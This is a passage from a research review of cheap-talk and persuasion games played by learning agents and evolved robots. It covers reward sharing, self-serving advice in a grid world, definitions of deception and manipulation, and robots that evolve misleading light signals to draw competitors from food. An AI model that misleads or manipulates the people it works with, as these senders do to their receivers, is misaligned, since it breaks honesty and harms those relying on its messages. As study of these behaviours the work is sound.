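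Others had reached similar conclusions about circles. A blog post, *A jolly little cheap-talk game* (2005), gives an informal proof that the intervals would have to keep growing all the way round, however small the bias. *Divergencia de intereses e informatividad de los mensajes* (Filipovich, 2008) also notes that a circle with squared losses has no partition equilibria. *Failure of communication despite close preferences* (Spector, 2002) shows that cheap talk can fail even when the players want almost the same thing. Filipovich describes Spector's result as showing that equilibria on a circle, unlike those on a line, do not approach full revelation as the bias shrinks to zero.

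Messages can be informative even at the largest possible bias if the receiver chooses at random. Filipovich constructs an equilibrium at this bias, which is half the circle, in which each message narrows the state to two opposite points. The receiver then picks at random between the two points a quarter of the way round from both. If the circle has a circumference of 1, each player always misses its target by 1/4 and loses 1/16, compared with an average of 1/12 under babbling. Filipovich argues that this is the most informative equilibrium possible on a circle, and that greater conflict can therefore go with more information, the reverse of Crawford and Sobel's result.

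Both players can gain in this example because squared losses penalize large misses disproportionately, and the messages let the players avoid the largest ones. The gain disappears with the losses that Noukhovitch and colleagues use. Any action is on average 90° from two opposite points, so a message that narrows the target to such a pair does not help the receiver.

### What the two experiments have in common

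The circular results therefore match Crawford and Sobel's in trend but not in equilibria. Communication between the agents had broken down by 120°, but in theory, if the receiver doesn't randomize, this game has no informative equilibria at any bias above zero. The practical limit probably reflects how little the agents could jointly gain at high biases and how hard it was to learn while each kept adjusting to the other.

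The successful agents on the circle were therefore communicating outside equilibrium. This fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' observation that their agents generally never settled on one policy, even when their losses stayed low. To summarize such runs, they averaged the losses over the last ten of 30 training periods. Calvano and colleagues also find that a learning sender with a large enough bias on a line keeps changing its code.

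The agents departed from equilibrium theory in opposite directions in the two experiments. With six states and a small bias, the theory allowed full revelation, but the tabular agents usually revealed less. On the circle, it ruled out useful messages at 30° and 60°, but the neural agents sent them. The experiments differ in the shape of the game, the type of agent and how the researchers chose their settings, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Training Noukhovitch and colleagues' networks on a line, where informative equilibria exist, would test whether the circle keeps the agents from settling.

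## Giving the sender a share of the receiver's reward

An experimenter can also change the conflict between agents by adjusting the reward weight β. With squared losses, raising β has the same effect on communication as reducing the bias, and algebra gives the size of the equivalent reduction.

### How sharing shrinks the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender's mixed reward is:

−(a − θ − b)² − β(a − θ)²

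Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the sender's new ideal action, θ + b/(1 + β). The same step for the receiver, which now cares a little about the sender's target, gives θ + βb/(1 + β). The distance between the two ideals is the effective bias:

b(1 − β)/(1 + β)

Completing the square turns each mixed reward into −(1 + β) times the squared distance between the action and that agent's new ideal, minus a constant. The agents are therefore playing Crawford and Sobel's game with a smaller bias, except that the receiver adds βb/(1 + β) to every action.

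Suppose b is 0.3. At β = 0 the bias exceeds 1/4, so babbling is the only equilibrium. At β = 0.5 the effective bias is 0.1, which allows two intervals that meet at 0.3. The receiver answers 0.25 for the lower interval and 0.75 for the upper one. A sender at the boundary wants 0.5, which is halfway between those answers, so it is indifferent between them. At β = 0.75 the effective bias is 0.043, which allows three intervals but is slightly too large for four.

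If only the sender's reward is mixed, the receiver still aims at θ and the effective bias is b/(1 + β). Even a sender that weights both rewards equally keeps half of its original bias, because its ideal action is halfway between the two targets.

| β, with b = 0.3 | Effective bias, both mixed | Most intervals | Variance removed | Effective bias, sender only | Most intervals | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
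| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 2 | 36% | 0.24 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 63% | 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0.043 | 3 | 83% | 0.171 | 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | 100% | 0.15 | 2 | 48% |

Sharing can also raise the agents' joint reward without any communication. If both agents babble at b = 0.3, the sum of their original losses falls from 0.257 at β = 0 to 0.217 at β = 0.5, because the receiver moves its fixed action from 0.5 to 0.6, toward what the sender prefers. An experimenter therefore needs a separate no-communication baseline for each β.

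The factor 1 + β affects learning but not equilibria. A softmax learner responds to the size of reward differences, so doubling them has the same effect as halving the temperature. Rescaling the mixed rewards would remove this side effect.

### Absolute losses

If each agent's loss is instead the plain distance between the action and that agent's target, the sender's ideal action stays at θ + b whenever β is below 1. This is because, between θ and θ + b, raising the action by 0.01 reduces the sender's own loss by 0.01 and adds only β × 0.01 for the receiver's loss. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender with b = 0.3 and β = 0.5 would exaggerate by the full 0.3, compared with 0.2 under squared losses.

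Sharing can still make vague messages more honest, because it changes how the sender compares actions on either side of its ideal. Suppose only the sender's reward is mixed, and the receiver's two actions at a boundary state are x below it and y above it. The sender's loss is (x + b) + βx from the lower action and (y − b) + βy from the upper one. These are equal when y − x = 2b/(1 + β), which makes each interval 4b/(1 + β) longer than the one below. Squared losses give the same rule, so for β < 1 the same intervals are possible with either type of loss, even though sharing moves the sender's ideal action only when losses are squared.

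At β = 1 with absolute losses, the sender becomes indifferent among all actions between the two targets, so exact reports are an equilibrium at any bias. With squared losses, the same β and b = 0.3, the sender can still credibly distinguish only two intervals.

### When a small share destroys communication

Sharing helps in these games because states and actions have a common order. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) shows that sharing can hurt in other games. In Barton's model, the sender gets a payoff that depends only on the receiver's action, plus a small share of the receiver's payoff. Without the share, informative equilibria can exist, but the sender must be indifferent among all the messages it sends (according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare), and even a tiny share breaks that indifference.

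When a sender is indifferent between messages, a small share of the receiver's reward sometimes leads it to choose the honest one. In one of Barton's examples, a broker earns a fee on every trade and advises a client on how much of an asset to hold. The client should hold more in higher states, and the broker's messages distinguish states above a threshold from those below it. The broker still communicates this way when it also cares slightly about the client's outcome.

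Another example is a salesperson who offers a cheap product and a premium one. The customer doesn't know whether the cheap one is good enough, or whether either product is suitable at all. In the informative equilibria, one message leads the customer to buy the premium product half the time and nothing otherwise, and they require the salesperson to send that message when neither product is suitable. A salesperson who cares slightly about the customer would rather steer them to the cheap product in that case, since it is a less costly mistake. The informative equilibria then no longer exist, leaving only babbling, which is worse for both.

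Barton also proves that a small negative weight on the receiver's payoff rules out all communication when the sender's own payoff doesn't depend on the state. The effect of a positive weight depends on the game, so the formula for the effective bias doesn't apply to shared rewards in general.

### Few experiments between the endpoints

No published experiment appears to raise β in small steps and measure what trained agents tell each other in a cheap-talk game. Cao and colleagues define a reward with adjustable weights but use only the two endpoints, even in their mixed communities. Noukhovitch and colleagues vary the bias rather than β.

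Researchers have trained agents with different degrees of concern for others in games without messages. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each agent a target angle that represents its preferred split of reward between itself and the rest of the group. The agent is trained on its game reward combined with a term for this preference, not on a weighted sum of its own and the others' rewards.

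Biologists have studied a similar question through relatedness, since natural selection can favor helping a relative even when it harms the helper. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes an experiment in which bacteria evolved at several levels of relatedness. At lower relatedness, a gene that helps produce their chemical signal was less active. This is evidence that signaling declines gradually as relatedness falls, but the comparison with trained agents is limited because the bacteria evolved over generations instead of learning from reward, and making the signal uses resources.

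The Sir Philip Sidney game is closer to the experiments with trained agents. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes a game in which a child, either needy or healthy, can send a costly signal before a parent decides whether to give it a resource. *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) trains reinforcement learners on this game. Within a range of parameters, they usually learn to give the resource without a signal. Near the edge of that range, fewer runs reach this outcome, though most still do. Concern for a partner can therefore make messages unnecessary as well as more honest. An experimenter who raised β would have to distinguish this silence from babbling caused by conflict.

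### A sender that commits to its policy

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, train agents at several levels of conflict and let the sender take a share of the receiver's reward. The sender commits to a message policy that the receiver can see, so the game is what economists call Bayesian persuasion rather than cheap talk. The sender can't switch to a message that earns it more reward after seeing the state, so it can make promises that a cheap-talk sender would break.

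In one of their two settings, a standard example, a professor knows whether a student is strong and either recommends the student to a recruiter or doesn't. One student in three is strong. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one. The professor earns 1 whenever the student is hired. Without information, hiring has an expected value of −1/3, so the recruiter hires nobody.

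| Professor's policy | Professor's reward | Recruiter's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, which leads to babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Commit to full honesty | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Commit to recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 |

Under cheap talk, the professor would recommend everyone and the recruiter would ignore the letters. With commitment, the professor does best by recommending as many weak students as possible while keeping recommended students worth hiring. If the professor recommends half of the weak students, a recommended student is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the recruiter expects to lose nothing by hiring. Garrido-Merchán calls this kind of policy deliberately noisy and notes that full disclosure would be strictly worse for the sender.

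Sreenivas and Larson trained both agents with simple methods that estimate the value of each choice. The professor fixed its policy for 50 letters at a time, and the recruiter saw both the policy and the recommendation. Over 200,000 letters, averaged across 100 trials, the professor settled on two policies. It recommended either every strong student and 45% of the weak ones, or no strong students and 55% of the weak ones. Both policies give the recruiter the same information, because under the second it can treat the absence of a recommendation as the good sign.

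The learned rate of 45% is the highest available rate below 50%, and it gives the recruiter a small expected gain from hiring. If the recruiter always responded optimally, the professor would earn 0.63 under this policy and the recruiter 0.03. Their average rewards during training were instead 0.54 and 0.06, probably because both agents were still exploring.

In a second run, the professor had finer choices and the average reward was lower, at 0.45. The paper reports that professors who recommended all strong students also recommended 52% to 62% of weak ones, and describes this as consistent with theory. But at those rates, the recruiter would lose by hiring. The paper may have switched the labels of the two groups of policies, because the rates it gives for the other group would fit the theory.

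These agents learned under commitment, so their success doesn't show whether cheap talk can stay informative. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that messages are mostly random early in training, and a receiver can quickly learn to ignore them. A receiver that sees the sender's policy doesn't have to learn from experience whether the messages are reliable.

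### Advice in a grid world

The other setting is a grid of 100 cells containing one apple and one diamond, each of which reappears elsewhere when collected. The receiver moves around the grid and earns reward only for apples. The sender sees everything and recommends moves. Sreenivas and Larson express the conflict as an angle between the agents' preferences. At 0° the sender is also rewarded only for apples, at 45° it is rewarded equally for apples and diamonds, at 90° it is rewarded only for diamonds, and at 180° it loses reward when the receiver collects an apple.

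The sender commits to recommending the receiver's best move with probability p and its own favorite move otherwise. The receiver learns when to follow this advice. When it ignores the advice, it heads for the nearest apple it can see, or moves at random if it can't see one. The receiver sees about 10% of the grid in the low-visibility condition and about 50% in the high-visibility condition.

| Angle | Receiver's reward, low visibility | Apples, diamonds | Receiver's reward, high visibility | Apples, diamonds |
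|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 75, 4 | 53.7 | 75, 4 |
| 30° | 45.2 | 66, 28 | 48.6 | 70, 7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 53, 45 | 46.6 | 68, 8 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 31, 62 | 43.3 | 65, 8 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 15, 69 | 35.3 | 57, 18 |
| 180° | −6.2 | 15, 68 | 31.8 | 53, 16 |

Judging by the apple counts, the rewards include a deduction of about 21 points per episode.

With low visibility, the sender typically chose p = 0 and recommended only its favorite moves. The receiver mostly followed them because it did even worse alone, with an average reward of −20.8. With high visibility, the receiver could earn 11.7 alone, and the sender gave honest advice more often, but less often as the conflict grew.

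Sreenivas and Larson explain this through the receiver's alternative. The receiver must do at least as well with the sender's advice as without it, so a receiver that can see more gets better advice. This can't fully explain the result, because at 45° the sender's self-serving advice earned the low-visibility receiver about 33, well above the 11.7 that a high-visibility receiver earns alone. By this argument, p = 0 should have been enough in both conditions. But the argument only compares always obeying with never obeying, and a receiver that can see an apple can ignore a recommendation to go elsewhere and still use the sender's advice at other times.

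The comparison with a receiver acting alone also exaggerates how informative the advice was. Even at 180°, where the sender wants the receiver to collect no apples, the receiver earned 14.6 more points than it did alone when visibility was low and 20.1 more when it was high. When Sreenivas and Larson gave the receiver a better way to search alone, these gains shrank to 1.6 and 1.9, less than the variation between trials. Most of the original gain probably came from replacing random wandering with purposeful movement, which brought the receiver within sight of more apples. At 90°, the gains were still 13 to 15 points with the better search method, so the advice was useful there.

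### Why a better-informed receiver may hear less

Under cheap talk, a receiver's own information can have the opposite effect. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias of 1/3. In the best equilibrium for a receiver with no other information, the sender reveals whether the state is 0. When the state is 0, an honest report leads to action 0 and a loss of 0.111 for the sender. Claiming that the state is higher leads to action 0.75, which overshoots the sender's ideal and increases the loss to 0.174.

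Now suppose the receiver also gets its own signal, which is correct 70% of the time and never mistakes 0 for 1 or the reverse. If the state is 0 and the sender claims it is higher, the receiver usually sees a signal of 0, concludes that the state must be 1/2 and chooses 0.5. Otherwise it chooses 0.65. The sender's expected loss from lying is now only 0.050, so it no longer reports state 0 honestly and communication breaks down. The receiver's own signal therefore leaves it worse off, raising its expected loss from 0.042 to 0.071.

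The receiver's private signal makes exaggeration safer because it pulls the receiver's action back toward the truth. Moreno de Barreda also identifies an opposing effect. A sender that dislikes risk has a reason to be more precise, because it can't predict how the receiver will combine a vague message with that signal. In her model the first effect is stronger, and a sufficiently accurate signal eliminates communication at any bias. She also cites models in which the receiver's information encourages honesty, for example by letting the receiver check the sender's claims.

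In the grid world, the sender had to choose its policy before seeing where the objects were, so it could not decide case by case whether to exaggerate. Training the same agents without this commitment would show whether the sender still gives better advice to a receiver that sees better.

### Does honesty jump at a threshold?

Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender propose a contract that combines an honesty level p with a share c of the receiver's reward. If the receiver rejects the contract, it gets no advice. If it accepts, the sender gets its own reward plus c times the receiver's, so c gives the sender the same incentive as β does when only the sender's reward is mixed. Under the contract, though, the receiver gives up what the sender gains.

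The sender's expected reward is a straight-line function of p, so theory predicts no gradual increase in honesty. Below a threshold share, the sender should offer the least honesty the receiver will accept. Above it, the sender should always recommend the receiver's best move. The threshold is:

ĉ = (what full honesty costs the sender) / (what full honesty gains the receiver)

In the recommendation-letter game, switching from advice that serves only the professor to complete honesty reduces the professor's reward from 1 to 1/3 and raises the recruiter's from −1/3 to 1/3, assuming the recruiter follows every recommendation. The professor's loss equals the recruiter's gain, so the threshold is 1, and no smaller share should make the professor honest. Consistent with this prediction, the professor kept much the same message policy with contracts. The professor's reward changed from 0.54 to 0.55,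 while the recruiter's fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

The grid world allows a rough check at lower thresholds. Estimated from the low-visibility results without payments, the threshold is about 0.55 at 30°, 0.73 at 45° and 0.69 at 60°. At 90° it is slightly above 1, so no possible share would be enough. These estimates roughly match where the sender's behavior changed in the low-visibility results with payments. At angles below 90°, the sender generally demanded at least 80% of the receiver's reward and gave more useful information. At 180°, it recommended only its own favorite moves and charged nothing.

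At 60°, payments moved the results only part of the way toward full honesty. They raised the number of apples from 31 to 46 and lowered the number of diamonds from 62 to 31, while full honesty would have led to about 75 apples and 4 diamonds. The results varied widely between trials, so some senders may have become fully honest while others didn't.

Payments also reduced the agents' combined reward at all six angles and both levels of visibility, although sometimes only slightly. At 45° with low visibility, full honesty should have raised the total from 83 to about 88, but the total fell to 75. A payment only moves reward from one agent to the other, so the receiver must have collected less. It may have rejected some contracts and then searched without advice.

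Because the sender chose p and c together, the experiment doesn't test the predicted jump directly. A direct test would fix c at a series of values and let the sender learn only p. It could also separate the effect of payment from the effect of commitment. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) proves that a sender that can commit to payments, but not to a message policy, can in some cases do as well as one that can commit to a message policy. The payments must be enforceable and include private randomness. A share of reward built into training is already enforceable, so an experimenter could raise it in steps while leaving the messages as cheap talk.

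## When information harms one side: manipulation and misleading messages

A message can be informative and still leave one of the agents worse off than silence would. The circular game shows this clearly because each agent's loss is the distance from the receiver's choice to its own target, and without a message that distance averages 90° for each agent. Here are four possible outcomes when the targets are 120° apart.

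| Outcome | Receiver's choice | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually useful messages | Halfway between the targets | 60° | 60° | 120° |
| Silence | Unrelated to the targets | 90° | 90° | 180° |
| Receiver reads what the sender would rather hide | The receiver's target | 120° | 0° | 120° |
| Sender steers the receiver to its cost | The sender's target | 0° | 120° | 120° |

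Noukhovitch and colleagues call the last two outcomes manipulation. Information passes between the agents, but one of them does worse than it would with no communication. They use the word "communication" only for transfers that benefit both agents. They take this distinction from research on animal signals.

By this definition, an agent can get what it wants without manipulating anyone. At a bias of 60°, a receiver that always hits its own target leaves the sender with a loss of 60°, which is better than 90°. Similarly, in Sreenivas and Larson's grid world, receivers that could see very little followed self-serving advice but did even worse without it.

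### Skyrms's definition of deception

Manipulation describes the average result of a whole pattern of play, whereas deception is usually a property of a single message. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition of deception in his 2010 book *Signals*. A message is misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises its probability for a false one. A misleading message is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so it can apply to insects and simple machines as well as people.

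In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis examine one of Skyrms's own games through a story about animals. A female is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. She signals to a male, who then chooses where they will mate. Each cell gives her payoff, then his.

| Female | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
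| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one message and aquatic females send another. The male does best to choose the beach after the first message and the water after the second. By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends the first message deceives him. Her message raises the probability he assigns to her being terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, although she isn't. She earns 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he earns 8 instead of 10.

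Fallis and Lewis object that the male has only learned something true, that she isn't aquatic. They compare him to someone who lifts one of three cups looking for a hidden ball and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though one of those cups must be empty, but lifting the first cup hasn't misled anyone. They argue that a message is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) raises a similar objection to Skyrms's claim that a sender could deceive with every signal it sends. In his examples, the receiver ends up knowing less than it could have, but it isn't misled.

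Skyrms also measures gains and losses against what would happen if the receiver knew the true state. Compared with silence, though, this code benefits both players. With no message, the male would choose the water, which would earn him 6.7 on average and the female 4. With the code, he averages 8.7 and she earns 10. The code therefore isn't manipulative, even if one of its messages meets Skyrms's definition of deception.

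### Why a well-adjusted receiver can't lose on average

The male's gain over silence is an example of a general result. Let a₀ be the action a receiver would choose with no message. After a message m, suppose it chooses a(m), the action with the highest expected payoff given how often the sender actually sends m in each state. It could still have chosen a₀, so:

expected payoff of a(m) after m ≥ expected payoff of a₀ after m

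This holds for every message, so we can weight each side by how often the sender sends each message and add up the results. The left side becomes the receiver's average payoff with messages, and the right side becomes its average payoff without them. The receiver therefore can't do worse on average than if it ignored the messages, whatever the sender is rewarded for.

Single messages can still hurt it. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, gives another code for the mating game, with one message for each meeting place:

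- Terrestrial females send "beach" 70% of the time and "land" 30%.
- Amphibious females send "water" 70% of the time and "beach" 30%.
- Aquatic females always send "water".

The male does best to go wherever the message indicates. When an amphibious female sends "beach", the probability he assigns to her being amphibious falls from 33% to 30%. Martínez confirms that this message also counts as misleading under Fallis and Lewis's stricter test. The male earns 8 points in that round, whereas without a message he would have gone to the water and earned 10. Yet he averages 9.3 points with this code, compared with 6.7 without messages, and the female averages 7.3 instead of 4.

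Martínez chose this code because it is halfway between the efficient outcome that is best for the female and the one best for the male. He argues that we should look at the whole code, not individual signals, to judge whether a sender is exploiting a receiver. However, the code is not an equilibrium, because terrestrial and amphibious females would both do better by always sending "beach", which would turn this code into the first one.

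Messages can cause a receiver lasting harm only if something stops it from responding optimally to the sender's actual policy. The receiver may lag behind a sender that keeps changing, misjudge what the messages mean, or be unable to carry out the best response.

Fireflies illustrate the first possibility. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus and eat the males that respond. When this mimicry began, the signal made males too confident that they had found a mate. Fallis and Lewis argue that once males have adjusted to the number of imitators, the signal is no longer misleading, because it correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby. A male that responds may still be eaten, but if he responds optimally, the chance of mating is worth the risk.

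The sender has no equivalent protection in general. Suppose the receiver in the two-box game can also leave both boxes shut, which earns it 0.6. The sender earns 1 if the boxes stay shut and nothing if the receiver opens either one. Without signals, the receiver leaves them shut because guessing would earn it only 0.5. But if it has learned that red means left and blue means right, it opens a box after either light. The sender then earns nothing whichever light it flashes, so it has no reason to abandon the honest code. Both agents are responding optimally to each other, yet the sender would earn more if there were no signals.

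### When the receiver reads too much

Noukhovitch and colleagues found senders in a similar position when they replaced the symbols in the circular game with continuous messages. The sender's network produced the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the message was a number drawn from it. They again searched 100 random combinations of settings at each bias.

The agents' total loss was lower with these messages than with symbols, but the losses were uneven. In the best runs at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver came close to its own target, while the sender's loss was usually close to the full bias, well above the 90° it would have lost by sending no messages. Across the 100 settings, the sender's loss tended to exceed the receiver's by about the size of the bias, and at 120° and 150° the sender rarely did better than it would have without messages. Manipulation also occurred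 in some runs with symbols, but much less often.

The total does not show which agent benefits, because any choice on the shorter arc between the two targets gives the same sum. At a bias of 120°, the total is 120° whether the choice falls midway between the targets or exactly on one of them. Causal influence has the same weakness, because the receiver responds strongly to messages in all three outcomes other than silence.

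To choose between settings, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose adding the squares of the two agents' losses instead. For a choice on the arc between the targets, this gives:

sum of squares = 2 × (distance from the halfway point)² + b²/2

The sum of squares is lowest when the choice is halfway between the targets. At a bias of 120°, the halfway choice scores 60² + 60² = 7,200, while a choice on one agent's target scores 0² + 120² = 14,400. The agents can still train on their ordinary losses, because the squared measure is only used to select settings afterward.

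Even this measure can favor manipulation over silence. With each agent's average loss squared, silence scores 90² + 90² = 16,200, which is worse than manipulation's 14,400. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and warn that the run it selects may still be manipulative, as happened with their continuous messages. They therefore add the condition that both agents must benefit from communication. Only the first outcome in the table above meets it.

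They describe the receiver as working out the sender's target despite the sender's best efforts. But in this game, unlike the one with the shut boxes, the sender could have protected itself by choosing messages without regard to its target. The receiver's choices would then have been unrelated to that target, and the sender would have lost 90° on average however the receiver responded. A sender that kept losing 120° or more was therefore failing to learn a simple improvement.

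A second version of the experiment supports this explanation. Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender's network produce the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance. This changed how training adjusted the network, but not the agents' rewards or, in principle, the messages available to the sender. Manipulation became much rarer. At 120° and 150°, losses were more evenly divided and overall performance was much better. The researchers conclude that optimization difficulties may explain the sender's poor results in the original version. The experiment is good evidence that a poorly trained sender can leak information, but not that high conflict alone lets receivers exploit senders.

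### A receiver that did worse than babbling

Condorelli and Furlan made low states more common in their six-state game, with probabilities falling steadily from 6/21 for state 0 to 1/21 for state 1. The receiver then did worse than under babbling, and the sender did better. They found this surprising because, in theory, the sender shouldn't be able to manipulate the receiver.

They say they don't have a convincing explanation, but suggest that the receiver may sometimes have several equally good responses to a message. Ties alone can't account for the shortfall, because equally good responses earn the receiver the same payoff, and it should do at least as well as under babbling whichever one it chooses. Ties could still affect how much the sender earns. They could also keep the agents switching between policies, so that the receiver was often responding to an outdated sender policy.

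A small error by the receiver could produce a similar pattern. If messages carried no information, the receiver's best available action would be 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.09. Choosing 0.4 instead would increase that loss by only 0.0033 but, at a bias of 0.3, would reduce the sender's expected loss from 0.2 to about 0.143. The receiver could easily make this mistake, because its learning rate of 0.1 gives most of the weight to its last 20 or so rewards, and these vary by far more than 0.0033.

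This calculation, which isn't in their paper, can't fully explain the shortfall either. The receiver should be just as prone to such errors when high states are more common, but Condorelli and Furlan report no shortfall in that version. Their conclusion suggests that communication may favor the sender in games where the two agents prefer different equilibria, but an unexplained result in one version of the game is weak support for that idea.

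### Robots that compete for food

Experiments with evolving robots show how misleading signals can arise when receivers initially have good reason to pay attention. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots searching for food in a 3-by-3-meter arena that also contained poison. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also emit blue light without penalty, and others could see it.

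A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for each twentieth at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that led others to the food therefore risked earning fewer points, even though emitting light did not itself lower its score.

Each robot had a small neural network whose connections were set by its genes, and it didn't learn from reward during its lifetime. The genes were random at the start. In each generation, Floreano and colleagues selected the most successful 20%, either as individuals or as whole colonies, and recombined and mutated their genes to produce the next generation. They also made the robots in a colony either genetically identical or unrelated, which gave four conditions. They ran each condition with 20 separate populations for 500 generations. Unrelated robots selected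 as individuals were the closest equivalent of selfish agents.

In the other three conditions, robots performed better when they could emit blue light. When identical robots were selected as colonies, 12 populations evolved to signal near the food and 8 near the poison. Robots usually approached the light in populations that signaled food and avoided it in those that signaled poison. Populations that signaled food scored higher, averaging about 260 compared with 197 for those that signaled poison.

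Unrelated robots selected as individuals did worse than similar robots whose lights had been disabled. In all 20 populations with working lights, the robots tended to emit light far from the food, but in 17 of them, robots were still attracted to the light.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved early, when robots emitted light at random. As robots got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so there was more light near food and following light helped robots find it. Robots then evolved to shine their lights elsewhere, which drew competitors away. In a separate experiment, robots forced to emit light at random did evolve to approach it, as this account predicts. Attraction also declined over the last 200 generations of the main experiment, which suggests that receivers were slowly adapting to the misleading signals.

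### Hiding information without eliminating it

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process generation by generation in a similar experiment with unrelated robots. They ranked the four quarters of each robot's view by the amount of blue light in each, then measured how well this ranking predicted the direction of the food. The index ranges from 0, if the light is unrelated to the food's direction, to 1, if the light always identifies that direction.

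At first, the robots gave away information by accident. The index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, as robots began to crowd around the food with their lights still flashing at random. It then fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were clearly less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison or elsewhere.

However, the index never fell to zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening pressure on senders to hide information. When light is a good guide to food, other robots follow it closely, so a robot that lights up while feeding soon has to compete for the food. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, and a feeding robot loses less by leaving its light on. Eventually, the pressure is too weak to remove the variation that mutations introduce.

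The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Pressure to reduce light near the food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The robots' behavior varied widely in the last ten generations, which is more consistent with weak pressure. About 62% never emitted light near the food, while 11% did so more than half the time.

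Mitri and colleagues also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then emitted light near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the amount of information didn't change significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, which compensated for each robot emitting light less often.

These results make it harder to call the light deceptive. An individual robot was less likely to light up at the food than elsewhere, but so many robots gathered there that the light could still indicate the food's location on average. If so, robots that approached the light were using a weak but real clue, not just failing to adapt to the senders' behavior.

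### More reliable signals among relatives

In a later experiment, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) varied the degree of conflict between robots. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, they formed groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1). Relatedness was the probability that a robot seeing a signal was a clone of the one that sent it. They evolved 30 populations at each level and selected the robots with the best individual scores.

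As relatedness rose, signals became more reliable (correlation 0.58) and performance improved (correlation 0.64). Relatedness had no significant effect on performance among robots that couldn't see blue light, so it probably helped by changing the signals. Performance improved gradually until relatedness reached 0.75, with no significant gain beyond that.

How often robots emitted light was a poor guide to how reliable the light was as a signal. Overall frequency didn't vary significantly with relatedness when emitting light carried no penalty. Among clones, populations that emitted more light performed better, but among unrelated robots they performed worse.

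Unrelated robots also did worse when they could see the light than when they were blind to it. Light that led robots away from the food is a more plausible cause than the loss of information, which is the explanation Mitri and colleagues give. They argue that robots that could be followed evolved to hide the food's location, while blind robots kept revealing it by accident. But blind robots couldn't use that information, so its loss can't explain why robots that could see the light did worse.

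Each robot could gain from following the light even if the group would do better without it, so poor group performance doesn't prove that following it was a mistake for each robot. The guarantee for receivers compares listening with ignoring when everyone else's behavior stays the same, but blinding every robot also changes how they crowd together and compete.

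## Messages that stay informative without settling

A message can inform a receiver that knows what it currently means, even if that meaning soon changes. Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, collected British press reports of footballers giving more than 100% effort. The figure of 110% appeared first, then 120%, 130% and 140%, each at about the time the previous one became common. Listeners discount a claim that everyone makes, so speakers move on to another.

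Something similar can happen in Crawford and Sobel's game. A sender that wants higher actions starts using a message that has so far meant a higher state. The receiver now gets that message in lower states on average, so it responds with a lower action. That action is lower than the sender wants in the higher state, so the sender switches to a different message there. The code keeps changing, but a receiver that adapts to it can still learn a good deal from each message.

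### A receiver that always knows the code

Calvano and colleagues study this process with a Q-learning sender and a receiver that always responds optimally to the sender's current policy. Their example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. They assume that hosts learn how the algorithm behaves faster than it changes, and that no single host tries to influence what the algorithm learns.

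In the simulations, the state is one of 21 values from 0 to 1, spaced 0.05 apart, and the sender has 21 messages to choose from. The sender's temperature falls to almost zero, but the sender still picks one message in 1,000 at random, and the receiver can't tell which.

The sender learns separately for each state and ignores how using a message in one state affects what that message achieves in others, so it can't commit to a code. Calvano and colleagues prove that if such a sender settles, it settles close to an equilibrium. They also show that the equilibria it can settle on depend on whether the sender is biased.

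### Why babbling unravels when interests agree

Suppose the bias is zero and the sender babbles, using all 21 messages equally often in every state. The receiver answers each message with 0.5. Then a chance variation in the sender's estimates makes the sender twice as likely to send one message, red, when the state is 0.9. The average state in which the sender uses red rises to about 0.518, and so does the receiver's answer to red.

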